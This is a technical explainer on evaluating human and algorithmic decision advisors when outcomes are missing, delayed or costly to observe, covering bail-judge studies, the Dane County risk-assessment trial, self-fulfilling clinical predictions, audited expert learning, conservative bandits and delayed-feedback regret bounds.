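### What the judge saw and the file left out

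Suppose a judge hears 1,000 defendants whose files all look alike. In the courtroom, the judge can also see who has come with family and who is making threats, but nobody writes this down. The judge releases 600 defendants, of whom 60 re-offend, and holds 400, of whom 240 would have re-offended.

The court uses these cases to compare two advisors. One is a program that recommends releasing everybody. The other is a clerk who sat in the courtroom and recommended holding 400 people, 300 of whom the judge also held.

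| Defendants | Number | Program right | Clerk right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released (outcome on record) | 600 | 540 (90%) | 520 (87%) |
| Held (outcome unknown) | 400 | 160 (40%) | 300 (75%) |
| All | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 820 (82%) |

On the recorded outcomes, the program is right slightly more often than the clerk. Across all defendants, it makes 300 mistakes and the clerk makes 180. The program looks good because the judge had already held most of the people for whom its advice was bad.

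Importance weighting and doubly robust estimation do not solve the problem, because the files leave out part of what influenced the judge. Based on the files, every defendant had a 60% chance of release, so importance weighting counts each released defendant as 1/0.6 people and estimates that 100 of the 1,000 would re-offend, when the true number is 300. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that the person in the file may also make decisions using private information. Loan applicants who turn down a bank's terms probably know things about their finances that the bank does not.

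### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Most courts have several judges, and some release more people than others. If a court assigns cases at random, its judges see similar defendants, so the lenient judges' files include outcomes for kinds of defendants whom the strict judges detain.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 900 |
| Released and re-offended | 120 | 200 |
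| Released and did not re-offend | 580 | 700 |

Lakkaraju and colleagues use such differences in a method called contraction. To test a program against the strict judge, the court takes the 900 defendants the lenient judge released and has the program rank them by risk. It then treats the 200 riskiest as held, which leaves 700 released, the same number as for the strict judge. If 90 of those 700 re-offended, the program's failure rate is 9% of all defendants, against the strict judge's 12%. The court knows the outcomes for all 700, so it doesn't have to guess any. What the judges saw in the courtroom doesn't matter, as long as defendants were assigned to judges at random.

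However, the method can test only rules that are stricter than the most lenient judge. The calculation counts the 100 people whom that judge held as held, even if the program would have released some of them. The 9% therefore reflects the decisions of both the judge and the program, and the program gets the credit if the judge spotted dangerous people whose files looked harmless.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used differences in judges' leniency to estimate what a machine learning program could achieve at bail hearings. According to the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's policy digest of the same name, if the program chose whom to hold, defendants would miss court 24.7% less often and commit 11.1% fewer crimes of other types, with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the court could hold 42.0% fewer people with no rise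 in missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues found similar gains in a national dataset. They also trained the program to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were a signal. The estimates are for a program that replaces the judges' predictions, so they do not show what happens if judges receive its advice and sometimes ignore it.

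Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, call contraction a heuristic and analyse the same kind of data with an instrumental variable. An instrumental variable changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. The judge's identity qualifies if judges differ in whom they release, their assignment is unrelated to the defendants' hidden features, and they affect the recorded outcome only by releasing or holding the person. The last condition would fail if, for example, the lenient judge also persuaded people to enter drug treatment.

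With two judges, the estimated re-offending rate for the whole population is

(difference in the share who were released and re-offended) / (difference in the share released).

In the example, this is (0.20 − 0.12)/(0.90 − 0.70), or 40%, which is too high to be the true rate. Of every 1,000 defendants, the lenient judge released 900, and 200 of those re-offended. The 100 defendants not released can add at most 100 more re-offenders, so the true rate is between 20% and 30%.

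The formula fails because the 200 extra people the lenient judge released were not typical defendants. The two judges agreed about the safest and the most dangerous people and differed about the rest. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is right only if, among people with the same file, the gap between the judges' release rates is unrelated to the risk of re-offending. They call this requirement overly strong, and without it they derive the tightest possible range, which here is 20% to 30%. They also show how to train a program that does well across the whole range.

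Some defendants have no chance of release under any judge. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, mention that the law may make a person ineligible for bail. Even lenient judges' decisions then can't show whether that person would have re-offended if released. They suggest using agreement among judges as evidence. If judges consistently hold a certain kind of defendant, the method records defendants of that kind as re-offenders. This is reasonable if the judges agree because they are right, but if they all share a prejudice, the method would record false outcomes based on it.

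### Limiting what the hidden information could do

An evaluator with no lenient judge for comparison can still estimate how bad the missing outcomes might be. Rambachan and colleagues do this by assuming a limit on how far average outcomes differ between selected and unselected people whose files look the same. Suppose the evaluator has only the second judge's files, where 22% of the released defendants re-offended, and assumes that the 100 held defendants would have re-offended at least as often but at most twice as often. That would add between 22 and 44 re-offenders, so the overall rate is between about 22% and 24%. Without the assumption, the range was 20% to 30%.

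The factor of two is the evaluator's judgement, since the files contain no information about it. But the evaluator can raise the factor until the comparison between two advisors reverses. A reversal at 1.1 means the conclusion is fragile, whereas if it takes a factor of 5, the conclusion is wrong only if the judge was extremely good at spotting danger.

Sometimes one advisor is better whatever the missing outcomes are. Suppose a court released 900 of 1,000 older defendants with no convictions, and 45 of them re-offended. Even if all of the other 100 would have re-offended, the total would be 145. An algorithm that recommends holding the whole group would therefore be wrong at least 855 times, while one that recommends releasing everyone would be wrong at most 145 times.

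In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) extend this reasoning to a choice among all possible algorithms when fairness also matters. They measure accuracy by the error rate in each of two groups, and unfairness by the gap between the groups' shares of adverse decisions. They give a test for whether an algorithm in current use could be efficient under at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If it could not, they construct a single replacement that has lower error rates in both groups and no larger gap, whatever the missing outcomes are.

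Evaluating advisors correctly is important for regulation because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, and under US employment law it matters whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy scores based only on observed outcomes may be too high. They also derive exact answers assuming that released and detained people with the same file would behave alike, but that assumption fails if judges use information that is not in the file. They have not yet applied the method to real data.

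### Randomising whether the judge sees the advice

A court can also produce better data, with a human still making every decision, by randomly choosing the hearings in which the judge sees the advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin.

The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses a person's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It scores the risks of missing a court date and of committing a new crime on six-level scales, and it flags a high risk of violent crime. A second formula uses the scores to recommend either a signature bond, which lets the person go without a deposit, or cash bail, which requires one.

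These decisions do not fully determine who is released. Some people pay their cash bail, and some with signature bonds stay in jail because immigration officials have asked the jail to hold them. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore judge each decision by whether the person would have committed a new crime if given a signature bond. A wrong release is a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime. An unnecessary bail is cash bail for someone who would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond.

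The researchers can count wrong releases but not unnecessary bails, so they do not know the judge's error rate with or without the advice. They can still calculate the difference between the two rates. Suppose each group has 1,000 hearings, and N people in each would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. N is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance.

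| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime (wrong release) | 190 | 170 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 560 | 580 |
| Cash bail, would have committed no crime (unnecessary bail) | N − 560 | N − 580 |
| Total errors | N − 370 | N − 410 |

In this example, the advice prevented 40 errors whatever N is, because each extra harmless person who gets a signature bond is one fewer who gets unnecessary bail.

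D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, shows that the result depends only on two figures that many organisations already track. If an unnecessary bail counts ℓ times as much as a wrong release, then

change in loss = (1 + ℓ) × change in wrong releases − ℓ × change in signature bonds.

With ℓ = 1, the example gives 2 × (−20) − 0, or −40. D'Amour's own example is lending, where a wrong acceptance mostly hurts the lender and a wrong refusal mostly hurts the applicant. To use the formula, whoever makes the comparison must choose ℓ, and so state how much the applicant's loss counts.

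The calculation assumes that the advice affects people only through the judge's decision. It would be wrong if the judge told defendants that a computer had rated them dangerous and this changed their behavior. It also assumes that advice in one hearing has no effect on later hearings. The measured effect would be too small if a judge learned patterns in the formula's advice and applied them in the other hearings. To reduce this risk, the researchers used only first arrests.

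### What the Dane County trial found

The data covered 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the full trial (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues 2024, the earlier version of the paper). The same judge heard cases with and without the advice.

| Judge's decision | Recommendation | Hearings without advice | Hearings with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
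| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Total | | 943 | 948 |

The judge made the same choice as the formula in 69.9% of hearings without seeing its recommendation and in 75.5% after seeing it. The advice changed some decisions, but the share of cash bails barely moved, from 25.2% to 25.6%. Total errors, wrong releases and unnecessary bails did not change significantly, either overall or for men, women, white or non-white people. The advice also did not make the judge more accurate when overruling the formula.

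By a rough calculation from the number of hearings, a simple comparison of the two groups has a margin of error of about seven percentage points for total errors, so a small improvement or harm could have gone unnoticed. Ben-Michael and colleagues nevertheless call the estimates relatively precise.

Judges made the decision in every hearing, but the researchers know what the formula would have recommended in each one. When the formula and the judge agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements affect the comparison. There were 284 disagreements in the hearings without advice. In 195 of them, the formula recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, so the record shows who was right. In the other 89, the judge imposed cash bail against the recommendation, so nobody knows what the person would have done on a signature bond.

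Each of those 89 cases could count for or against the formula, so the difference in total errors has a range of 178 cases, or about 19 percentage points. In the hearings with advice, only 70 cases are unknown, and the range is about 15 points. Using both groups together can narrow the range further. A person's chance of re-offending on a signature bond doesn't depend on the group, so the researchers can take the number of re-offenders from the group where more of them were observed, and do the same separately for people who did not re-offend. D'Amour notes that this gives a tighter range than Lakkaraju and colleagues' approach of comparing an algorithm with the single most lenient decision-maker.

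A range can be enough for a firm conclusion. The formula certainly causes more unnecessary bails than the judge if more than 89 of the 195 people stayed out of trouble, but it certainly makes more total errors only if more than 142 did. In the whole sample, 25% committed a new crime. At that rate, about 146 of the 195 would have stayed out of trouble, which is far above the first threshold but barely above the second.

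The trial's results fit this pattern. The formula alone would have caused significantly more unnecessary bails, overall and among men and non-white people. Its total error rate was significantly higher only for non-white people. The differences in wrong releases were generally not significant. In the earlier version's results for violent crime, the formula's total error rate was significantly higher than the judge's.

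Whether the judge or the formula is better depends on how much an unnecessary bail matters compared with a wrong release. If it counts at least 1.78 times as much, the data favour the judge. Below that, they do not settle the question, and they do not favour the formula at any weight from 0.01 to 100. For violent crime, the data already favour the judge at a weight of 0.35.

The method can evaluate any algorithm whose recommendations the researchers can compute, so they also gave the formula's inputs to Llama 3, a 2024 language model that newer models have since surpassed. Llama 3 would also have imposed unnecessary bail many more times than the judge did, in every group.

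They then looked for cases in which the advice would help. The best rule showed the recommendation only when the scores for missing court and for new crime were fairly high and the violence flag was on, which would lower the error rate by about one percentage point. They tested rules for following the formula outright more cautiously, requiring the formula to beat the judge even if all the unknown outcomes counted against it. The best of these rules also followed the formula only in cases with many risk factors, and the gain was 0.4 points.

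Ben-Michael and colleagues present these results as an illustration because the trial's final analysis is still to come. They also acknowledge that their definition of an error does not account for the effect of cash bail. If someone would commit a crime with or without cash bail, the judge's decision to impose it counts as correct even though it does not prevent the crime.

### Predictions that stay accurate while doing harm

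Advice can change outcomes so that they agree with it, and then even a complete record of outcomes is misleading. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to spare dying cancer patients unnecessary radiotherapy. The hospital treats only those with the best chance of surviving six months, which a model predicts from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy.

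Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours.

| | Survive six months, everyone treated | Survive six months, only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumour | 40 | 20 |
| Slow-growing tumour | 60 | 60 |

Twenty more patients die under the new policy, yet the model seems to have improved. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the patients with worse predicted outcomes now die even more often.

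van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen under ordinary conditions. They assume that the model uses one yes-or-no feature, that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. The new policy then changes the treatment of only one of the two groups. If that group's results move further away from the other group's, the AUC rises, whether the change helped or harmed the patients. In their simulations, harmful models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

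A rising AUC can therefore be good or bad news. It depends on what doctors did before and whom the new policy treats.

| Earlier policy | New policy treats only | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | patients likely to do well | harm | benefit |
| Treat no one | patients likely to do well | benefit | harm |
| Treat everyone | patients at high risk | benefit | harm |
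| Treat no one | patients at high risk | harm | benefit |

The last row covers a successful heart drug. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks without it, and the drug halves the number in the high-risk group to 15. The AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the model helped to prevent the attacks that it predicted. If a hospital withdrew the model for its poor accuracy, heart attacks in the high-risk group would rise back to 30. The model's accuracy before the hospital started using it doesn't determine whether using it does harm either, because the conditions for harm don't include that accuracy.

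Calibration is another common check. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients with a predicted survival chance of 40% do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after the hospital adopts it has not changed outcomes, and so was useless for choosing treatments. In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would reveal a problem, because the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But the usual response is to retrain the model on the new records. It would then predict 20%, matching the results, and the hospital would have even more reason to withhold the treatment.

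To find the harm, the hospital has to compare patients whose doctors use the model with similar patients whose doctors don't, as the Dane County researchers did with the judge's hearings. Such a trial compares how many patients survive in each group, regardless of what the model predicted. In the example, 50% would survive without the model and 40% with it.

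## Paying for feedback through audits and controlled exploration

The Dane County researchers got usable outcomes by changing how the hearings ran. A learner can sometimes get outcomes more directly by paying someone to check. Suppose the files at the service desk no longer show which department should have received each request, but a supervisor can reopen a closed request and find out for a fee. The audit shows whether each of the eight advisors was right, including those the learner didn't follow. The learner has to decide how many audits to buy and which requests to audit.

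### Auditing a random sample

Helmbold and Panizza introduced this problem in 1997. Its usual name is "label-efficient prediction". Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, worked out how small the regret can be for a fixed number of audits. Their algorithm is Hedge with a coin toss added:

1. Pick an advisor at random, in proportion to weight, and follow the recommendation.
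2. Audit the request with a small probability ε.
3. After an audit, multiply each advisor's weight by exp(−η × its loss / ε). Without an audit, leave all the weights as they are.

A learner with m audits to spend over T rounds sets ε to m/T. Dividing by ε is importance weighting again, and the proof is EXP4's with 1/ε in place of K. It limits the regret to (ln N)/η + ηT/(2ε), and the best η gives

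regret ≤ T × √(2 ln N / m).

With 1,000 audits, the service desk misroutes on average at most 645 more requests than the best advisor. With 2,500 audits the bound is 408, the same as EXP4's when it gets one department's result for each of the 10,000 requests. Hoeffding's lemma fails for EXP4 but works here because an audit shows every advisor's loss. It would halve the audit bounds, but the figures below use the published formula.

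The limit on regret per request depends on the number of audits m, not on the number of requests T. With a thousand audits, regret is at most about 6.4% of requests, whether the desk handles ten thousand or ten million. No algorithm can guarantee a regret that falls faster than 1/√m. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* proves that with two advisors and m audits, some sequence of outcomes forces a regret of at least 0.14T/√m, which is 44 for a desk with 10,000 requests and 1,000 audits.

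These limits apply to regret averaged over the coin tosses. A second theorem in the book covers single runs, but its constants are large. With 1,000 audits, it guarantees with 95% probability that regret stays below about 5,700, which is more than half the number of requests.

The learner can keep the same advisor until the next audit, so that it never changes advisors more often than it audits. The average bound still holds if the outcomes don't react to the learner's choices. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) shows that random audits can turn any algorithm designed for full feedback, not only Hedge, into one that rarely asks for outcomes.

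### The best audit rate

Suppose an audit costs c, measured in misrouted requests. The audits then cost cm in total, while the regret bound falls like 1/√m. The sum is smallest when

m = (T × √(2 ln N) / (2c))^(2/3),

and at that point the audits cost half as much as the regret they leave. The total is then 3 × (c ln N / 2)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), which is the growth rate of the "hard" games in partial monitoring.

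| Price of an audit | Best number of audits in 10,000 requests | Cost of audits | Regret bound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,183 | 218 | 437 | 655 |
| 1 | 470 | 470 | 941 | 1,411 |
| 10 | 101 | 1,013 | 2,026 | 3,039 |

At a price of 1, the desk should audit about 4.7% of its requests. Each wrong recommendation found in an audit then reduces that advisor's weight by about 9%. Over a million requests, the best audit rate falls to about 1%. At a price of 10, the guarantee may not justify the price of the audits. For example, if the best advisor misroutes 2,000 requests and the eight advisors average 4,000, a learner who never audits and picks advisors at random has a regret of 2,000.

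*Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (2014) studies a learner who pays separately to see the result of each action. It proves that regret of order T^(2/3) is unavoidable in this setting too, up to logarithmic factors.

### Why audits must be unpredictable

A fixed schedule, such as auditing every twenty-first request, also comes to about 470 audits, but a clerk who works it out can take care only on the audited requests. Suppose he misroutes 5% of those and 50% of the rest, while a program misroutes 20% of all requests. His audited error rate is a quarter of the program's, so if these two are the only advisors and the learner keeps the settings above, it follows the clerk on roughly nine requests in ten. It then misroutes about 4,500 requests, compared with 2,000 if it had always followed the program.

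If the supervisor tosses a coin for each request after the advice is in, the clerk can't predict which requests will be audited. Either he takes care on every request, or his audited error rate shows how careless he is. The audit rate of 4.7% can be public, and the proof holds even if an opponent knows every past toss and every past choice of advisor, as long as the current toss remains hidden. The tosses must also be independent of one another. If the supervisor avoids auditing two requests in a row because that feels fairer, the clerk knows he can be careless right after an audit.

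The guarantee therefore holds only if the advice and the outcome in a round do not depend on that round's toss and the learner knows the probability of the toss. The second condition fails if the supervisor chooses requests by hunch, or if something connected with the outcome triggers the audit.

Suppose the desk stops using the coin and audits only the requests that customers complain about, which are the ones it misrouted. One program misroutes 20% of requests and another 30%, independently of each other. When the learner follows the better program, every audited request is one that program got wrong, while the other program got only 30% of them wrong. The audits therefore count more against whichever program the learner is following. The weights settle where the audits count equally against both programs, and the learner then follows the better one only about 63% of the time. It misroutes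 23.7% of requests instead of 20%, and more audits of the same kind do not close the gap.

Complaints can still guide the audits if the desk sets the audit probabilities beforehand. It could audit half of the requests that draw complaints and 2% of the rest, then divide each loss it observes by the probability of auditing that request.

Random audits catch repeated bad advice much more easily than a single instance. If 4.7% of requests are audited, an advisor can give deliberately bad advice on 14 requests and still have an even chance that none of those 14 is audited.

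### Auditing where the advisors disagree

A fixed audit rate wastes money on requests where the advisors agree. For yes-or-no questions, Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, let the probability of an audit depend on the split. If advisors with a share x of the weight say yes, it is enough to audit with probability

4x(1 − x) + η/3,

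or 1 if this is larger. With Hedge's learning rate for eight advisors and 10,000 rounds, the learner always audits an even split. It audits 37% of the time when the weight divides 90 to 10, and 5% of the time when it divides 99 to 1. As before, it divides each loss by the probability that it used.

The regret bound is then 102, the same as Hedge's bound when the learner audits every round. In the worst case the learner has to audit a constant fraction of the rounds, since no method with fewer audits can keep the regret to the order of √T. The learner can audit less when one advisor is better than all the others by at least Δ on average in every round. It then needs about √T/Δ² audits, ignoring logarithmic factors. If Δ is 0.2, that is about 2,500 audits in 10,000 rounds, or 25,000 in a million.

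This method is designed to match the regret of full feedback, however much the audits cost. If each audit costs 1, its 2,500 audits and regret of 102 total about 2,600, well above the 1,411 that a fixed rate guarantees. If each audit costs 0.1, its total is about 350, compared with about 655 for the fixed rate.

### Limiting what exploration can cost

Sometimes the learner can see results only by following an advisor, so exploring means following some bad advice. An organisation that already has a tolerable advisor may want to limit the resulting losses in advance. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company that wants to try new website designs but can't let its revenue fall more than 10% below the present level at any time. After every round, the total expected reward must be at least 1 − α times what the default would have earned.

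Suppose the desk's default is a clerk who routes 80% of requests correctly, and α is 10%. The learner's expected number of correct routings must then never fall below 72% of the requests so far. Each request that goes to the clerk adds 0.08 to the margin above that floor. The learner has no data on an untried advisor, so it must allow for him always being wrong, and trying him once could use up 0.72 of the margin. It can therefore try someone new on the tenth request at the earliest. If an advisor turns out to be right half the time, each further trial uses 0.22, which takes about three requests to the clerk to restore.

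The simplest algorithm follows the default until the budget could absorb the worst-case regret of an ordinary bandit algorithm, and then runs that algorithm without restrictions. This multiplies the regret by about 1/(α × the default's success rate), which is 12.5 at the desk. Wu and colleagues propose Conservative UCB, which decides in every round whether to explore. It picks the advisor who could plausibly be the best given the results so far, and computes a pessimistic estimate of the budget if it follows him. If the estimate is not negative, it follows him, and otherwise it uses the default. The constraint then adds a term to the regret instead of multiplying it. No algorithm can avoid some added term, even if the constraint applies only at the end of the run.

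The constraint holds with high probability, but it applies to total performance, not to each request. After 5,000 requests with the clerk, the budget is 400 correct routings, and the learner could misroute the next 555 requests in a row without breaking the rule. A long period of good service therefore allows a worse failure later. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter version, which requires every action's expected reward to be at least 1 − α times the default's. That rules out the 555 failures, but it still allows an action that usually does well and is occasionally disastrous.

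### A safe baseline against adversarial losses

Conservative UCB assumes that each advisor's success rate stays fixed. When losses are arbitrary, the learner loses more because it has to keep exploring in case a bad advisor becomes good. Lattimore proved in 2015 that a learner with bandit feedback can't keep its regret against one fixed default action below a constant without risking regret proportional to T against the others. To keep its regret against the default that low, it must hardly ever choose another action, so it can't notice when one becomes better.

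Following earlier work by Müller and colleagues, *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) avoids the impossibility by changing the default to a random baseline that gives every action at least a small probability δ. With the desk's eight advisors as the actions, the baseline might follow the trusted clerk 93% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The algorithm mixes this baseline with an ordinary bandit learner whose regret is at most a known number R.

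At first, the learner makes only a fraction 1/R of the choices, so if it is R worse than the baseline, the mixture loses 1 point. Meanwhile, the algorithm estimates how the baseline compares with the best alternative. The learner is at most R behind the best alternative, so once the baseline is more than 2R behind, the learner has beaten the baseline by at least R and the mixture has gained at least 1 point. The algorithm then restarts with twice the fraction. The next phase can lose or gain 2 points, the one after that 4, and so on. If three phases end in gains and the fourth in a loss, the mixture has gained 1 + 2 + 4 and lost 8, a net loss of 1.

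The expected loss therefore stays within a constant of the baseline's, and the regret against the best single action is on the order of √(T ln A / δ), where A is the number of actions. At the desk, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors, this is about 1,440 when δ is 1%, and about 410 when the baseline picks all eight advisors equally often. Hu and colleagues prove that regret must grow in this way as δ shrinks for any learner with such a tight limit against the baseline. Their algorithm also handles late outcomes, which make it harder to tell when the baseline has fallen behind.

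The test used 100 actions and 50,000 rounds, and the best action kept changing. The method's loss stayed close to the baseline's or below it, with and without delays. But the baseline put about 90% of its probability on the action that was best in hindsight, so the test gives little evidence about how the method performs with a mediocre baseline. The worst-case formula gives about 15,000 for this run, nearly a third of the largest possible loss.

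"Safe" here means that the expected total is almost as good as the baseline's, but the baseline itself can still do harm. Over 10,000 requests, the desk's baseline follows each of the seven less trusted advisors about 100 times, so if one of them might recommend something disastrous, the baseline will probably do it. A default that never takes a dangerous action doesn't meet the condition on δ. A limit on the total also doesn't help with a mistake that no later round can repair. For such mistakes, Plaut and colleagues have the learner ask a mentor before it acts.

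### Paying to hear the advice

So far the advice has been free, but specialists charge for opinions, and running a large language model on every question costs money. If the learner sees every outcome but hears only M of the N advisors each round, its regret is at most of the order of √((N/M) × T ln N), according to *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*. Hearing two of the eight advisors instead of all of them doubles this bound.

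Under bandit feedback, hearing a few more advisors may not lower the regret rate. Kale (2014), in *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice*, found that when a learner chooses among K options and hears M of N advisors each round, regret over T rounds grows like √(min(K, M) × (N/M) × T), apart from logarithmic factors. With four departments and eight advisors, the rate is the same whether the learner hears one, two or four advisors. Two advisors may name different departments, and the learner then sees the result for only one of them. Hearing all eight lowers the rate by a factor of only √2.

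*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of expert answers needed to train a router for learning to defer, which usually requires every expert's answer to every training example. The correct answers are already known, and the expense is in querying the experts. For each example, the algorithm picks one expert at random and measures how much the routing rules that still fit the data well disagree about sending the example to that expert. The more they disagree, the more likely the algorithm is to query the expert. It applies importance weighting to the results and drops rules that perform too much worse than the best.

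The experiments used ten public datasets and simulated one expert for each class, who was always right about that class and guessed on the others. The router was about as accurate as one trained on every expert's answers, but needed only 35–40% of the expert runs on datasets with two classes and under 30% on those with more. Much of this reduction comes from the limit of one expert per example, which alone cuts the runs to 50% with two experts and to 4% with the 26 experts of one dataset. However, with two experts, 10,000 examples and 2,048 candidate rules, the theoretical bound on the router's extra loss is slightly above 1, the largest loss possible, so it guarantees nothing until there are more examples.

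### Buying an answer without following it

All these methods judge advice as it stands, which can undervalue an advisor whose mistakes are predictable. A weather model that always forecasts three degrees too warm has a poor record, but subtracting three degrees makes it accurate. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that has a free prediction of its own and can pay for one expert's answer in each round. Before buying, the learner chooses a formula that will correct the answer according to how far it is from the learner's own prediction. The learner sees the true outcome in every round, whether or not it bought an answer.

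The learner has to judge an expert while it is still learning how to correct that expert's answers. After a few bad results it may stop buying answers, which leaves it unable to improve its corrections, much like the lender who stops granting loans on a good advisor's word. The algorithm therefore calculates how much of the past error could be due to unfinished corrections and allows for it when deciding whether an expert is worth the fee. Compared with a learner who knows the probabilities and picks the best expert and correction each time, its regret grows like √T log T. The proof assumes that buying an answer doesn't affect the outcome, and that simple formulas describe both the best corrections and the errors that remain after them.

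The researchers compared it with seven methods that use answers unchanged, on one synthetic stream and three streams based on weather records. They measured loss as the squared prediction error plus any fees.

| Stream | Corrected answers | Best of seven methods without correction | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.0809 | 0.0832 | 2.7% |
| Melbourne | 4.491 | 4.614 | 2.7% |
| Jena | 3.728 | 4.022 | 7.3% |
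| Delhi | 2.592 | 2.637 | 1.7% |

On the Jena and Delhi streams the algorithm bought an answer in every test round, so these results don't test whether it can choose when to buy. A separate comparison on the Jena data tests this by varying the fee. As the fee rose fiftyfold, from about 0.17, the share of rounds with a purchase fell from 96% to 0.1%. The algorithm had the lowest cost at every fee, although at the highest fee its cost was 4.174 against 4.182 for the next best. Most of the benefit seems to come from the corrections rather than the choice of when to buy. When Montreuil and colleagues gave a simpler purchasing rule the same corrections, it did as well as the algorithm on three of the four streams.

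## When outcomes arrive late

An audit can reveal only outcomes that already exist. A supervisor can reopen a closed request, but nobody can check in a pension plan's second year whether it will pay enough in its thirtieth. The learner has to keep choosing between advisors while it waits for the outcome.

Suppose the service desk has bandit feedback again, but each result arrives only after another 1,000 requests. The learner handles the first 1,000 requests with all eight weights at 1. From then on it receives one result per request, each 1,000 requests old. If a good advisor starts making mistakes, the learner handles 1,000 more requests before it sees the first mistake.

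The usual measure of the problem is the total delay, D, which adds up how many rounds each outcome takes to arrive. At the desk, D is 10,000 × 1,000, or about ten million. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026) prove in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* that adding up the number of outcomes missing in each round always gives the same total.

### Why the learner has to react less

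A learner that reacts to late results as strongly as to fresh ones can do far worse than chance. Suppose program A is right on the first 1,000 requests, wrong on the next 2,000, right on the 2,000 after that, and so on, while program B is right exactly when A is wrong. Over 10,000 requests, each misroutes 5,000. For simplicity, suppose also that the late results show how both programs did, so the learner can run Hedge.

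At Hedge's usual learning rate for the desk, 0.041, the results of the first 1,000 requests move nearly all the weight to A just as A starts to fail. By the time the results of those failures have moved the weight to B, A is right again. The learner keeps switching too late for the rest of the run and misroutes more than 9,300 requests. At a rate of 0.00046, the leading program never gets more than about 61% of the weight, so the learner still favours the wrong program, but only slightly, and misroutes about 5,500.

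The lower learning rate also makes Hedge slower to find a good advisor. In the earlier example, one advisor loses 0.2 per round and the other seven each lose 0.4. There, the good advisor holds 24% of the weight after 100 rounds. At the lower rate and with a delay of 1,000 rounds, that advisor reaches 24% only at the end of the 10,000 rounds.

### EXP4 with late outcomes

Levy, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation*, adapt EXP4 to late feedback. The learner chooses an action as before, but it keeps a record of the advice and the action's probability until the loss arrives. It then does three things:

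1. Calculate the probability that the current weights would give the same action for the same old request.
2. Divide the loss by this probability or by the original one, whichever is larger.
3. Charge the result to every advisor who recommended the action, and multiply each of their weights by exp(−η × the charge).

The second step prevents an old result from having too much influence. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.05 when the learner took it, and the advisors who recommended it have since gained half of the total weight. If the action's loss was 1, ordinary importance weighting would assign those advisors an estimated loss of 20, while the adapted rule assigns them 2. The adapted rule's estimates are too low on average, but the error is small if the weights have changed little since the learner acted.

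Levy and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηKT + 2ηD.

The first two terms are familiar and come from starting without knowledge and reacting to noise. The third comes from delay. Each arriving outcome shifts the advisors' shares of the weight by at most η in total, on average. If 1,000 other outcomes arrive while one is delayed, the shares shift by at most 1,000η. Summed over all outcomes, this drift is about ηD. It counts twice, because the learner has acted on old weights and because the estimated losses are too low.

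Only a smaller η reduces the drift. Levy and colleagues set it to √(ln N / (KT + D)), which is 0.00046 for the desk, and the regret is then of order

√(KT ln N) + √(D ln N).

At the desk, these two terms are about 288 and 4,560. The delay term is larger whenever the average delay in rounds exceeds the number of actions, which is four here. Waiting 1,000 requests for a result therefore adds far more to the regret bound than never seeing how the other three departments would have done.

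| Delay of each outcome | Total delay D | √(D ln N) | Full regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 577 |
| 10 requests | 100,000 | 456 | 1,465 |
| 100 requests | 1,000,000 | 1,442 | 4,355 |
| 1,000 requests | 10,000,000 | 4,560 | 13,690 |

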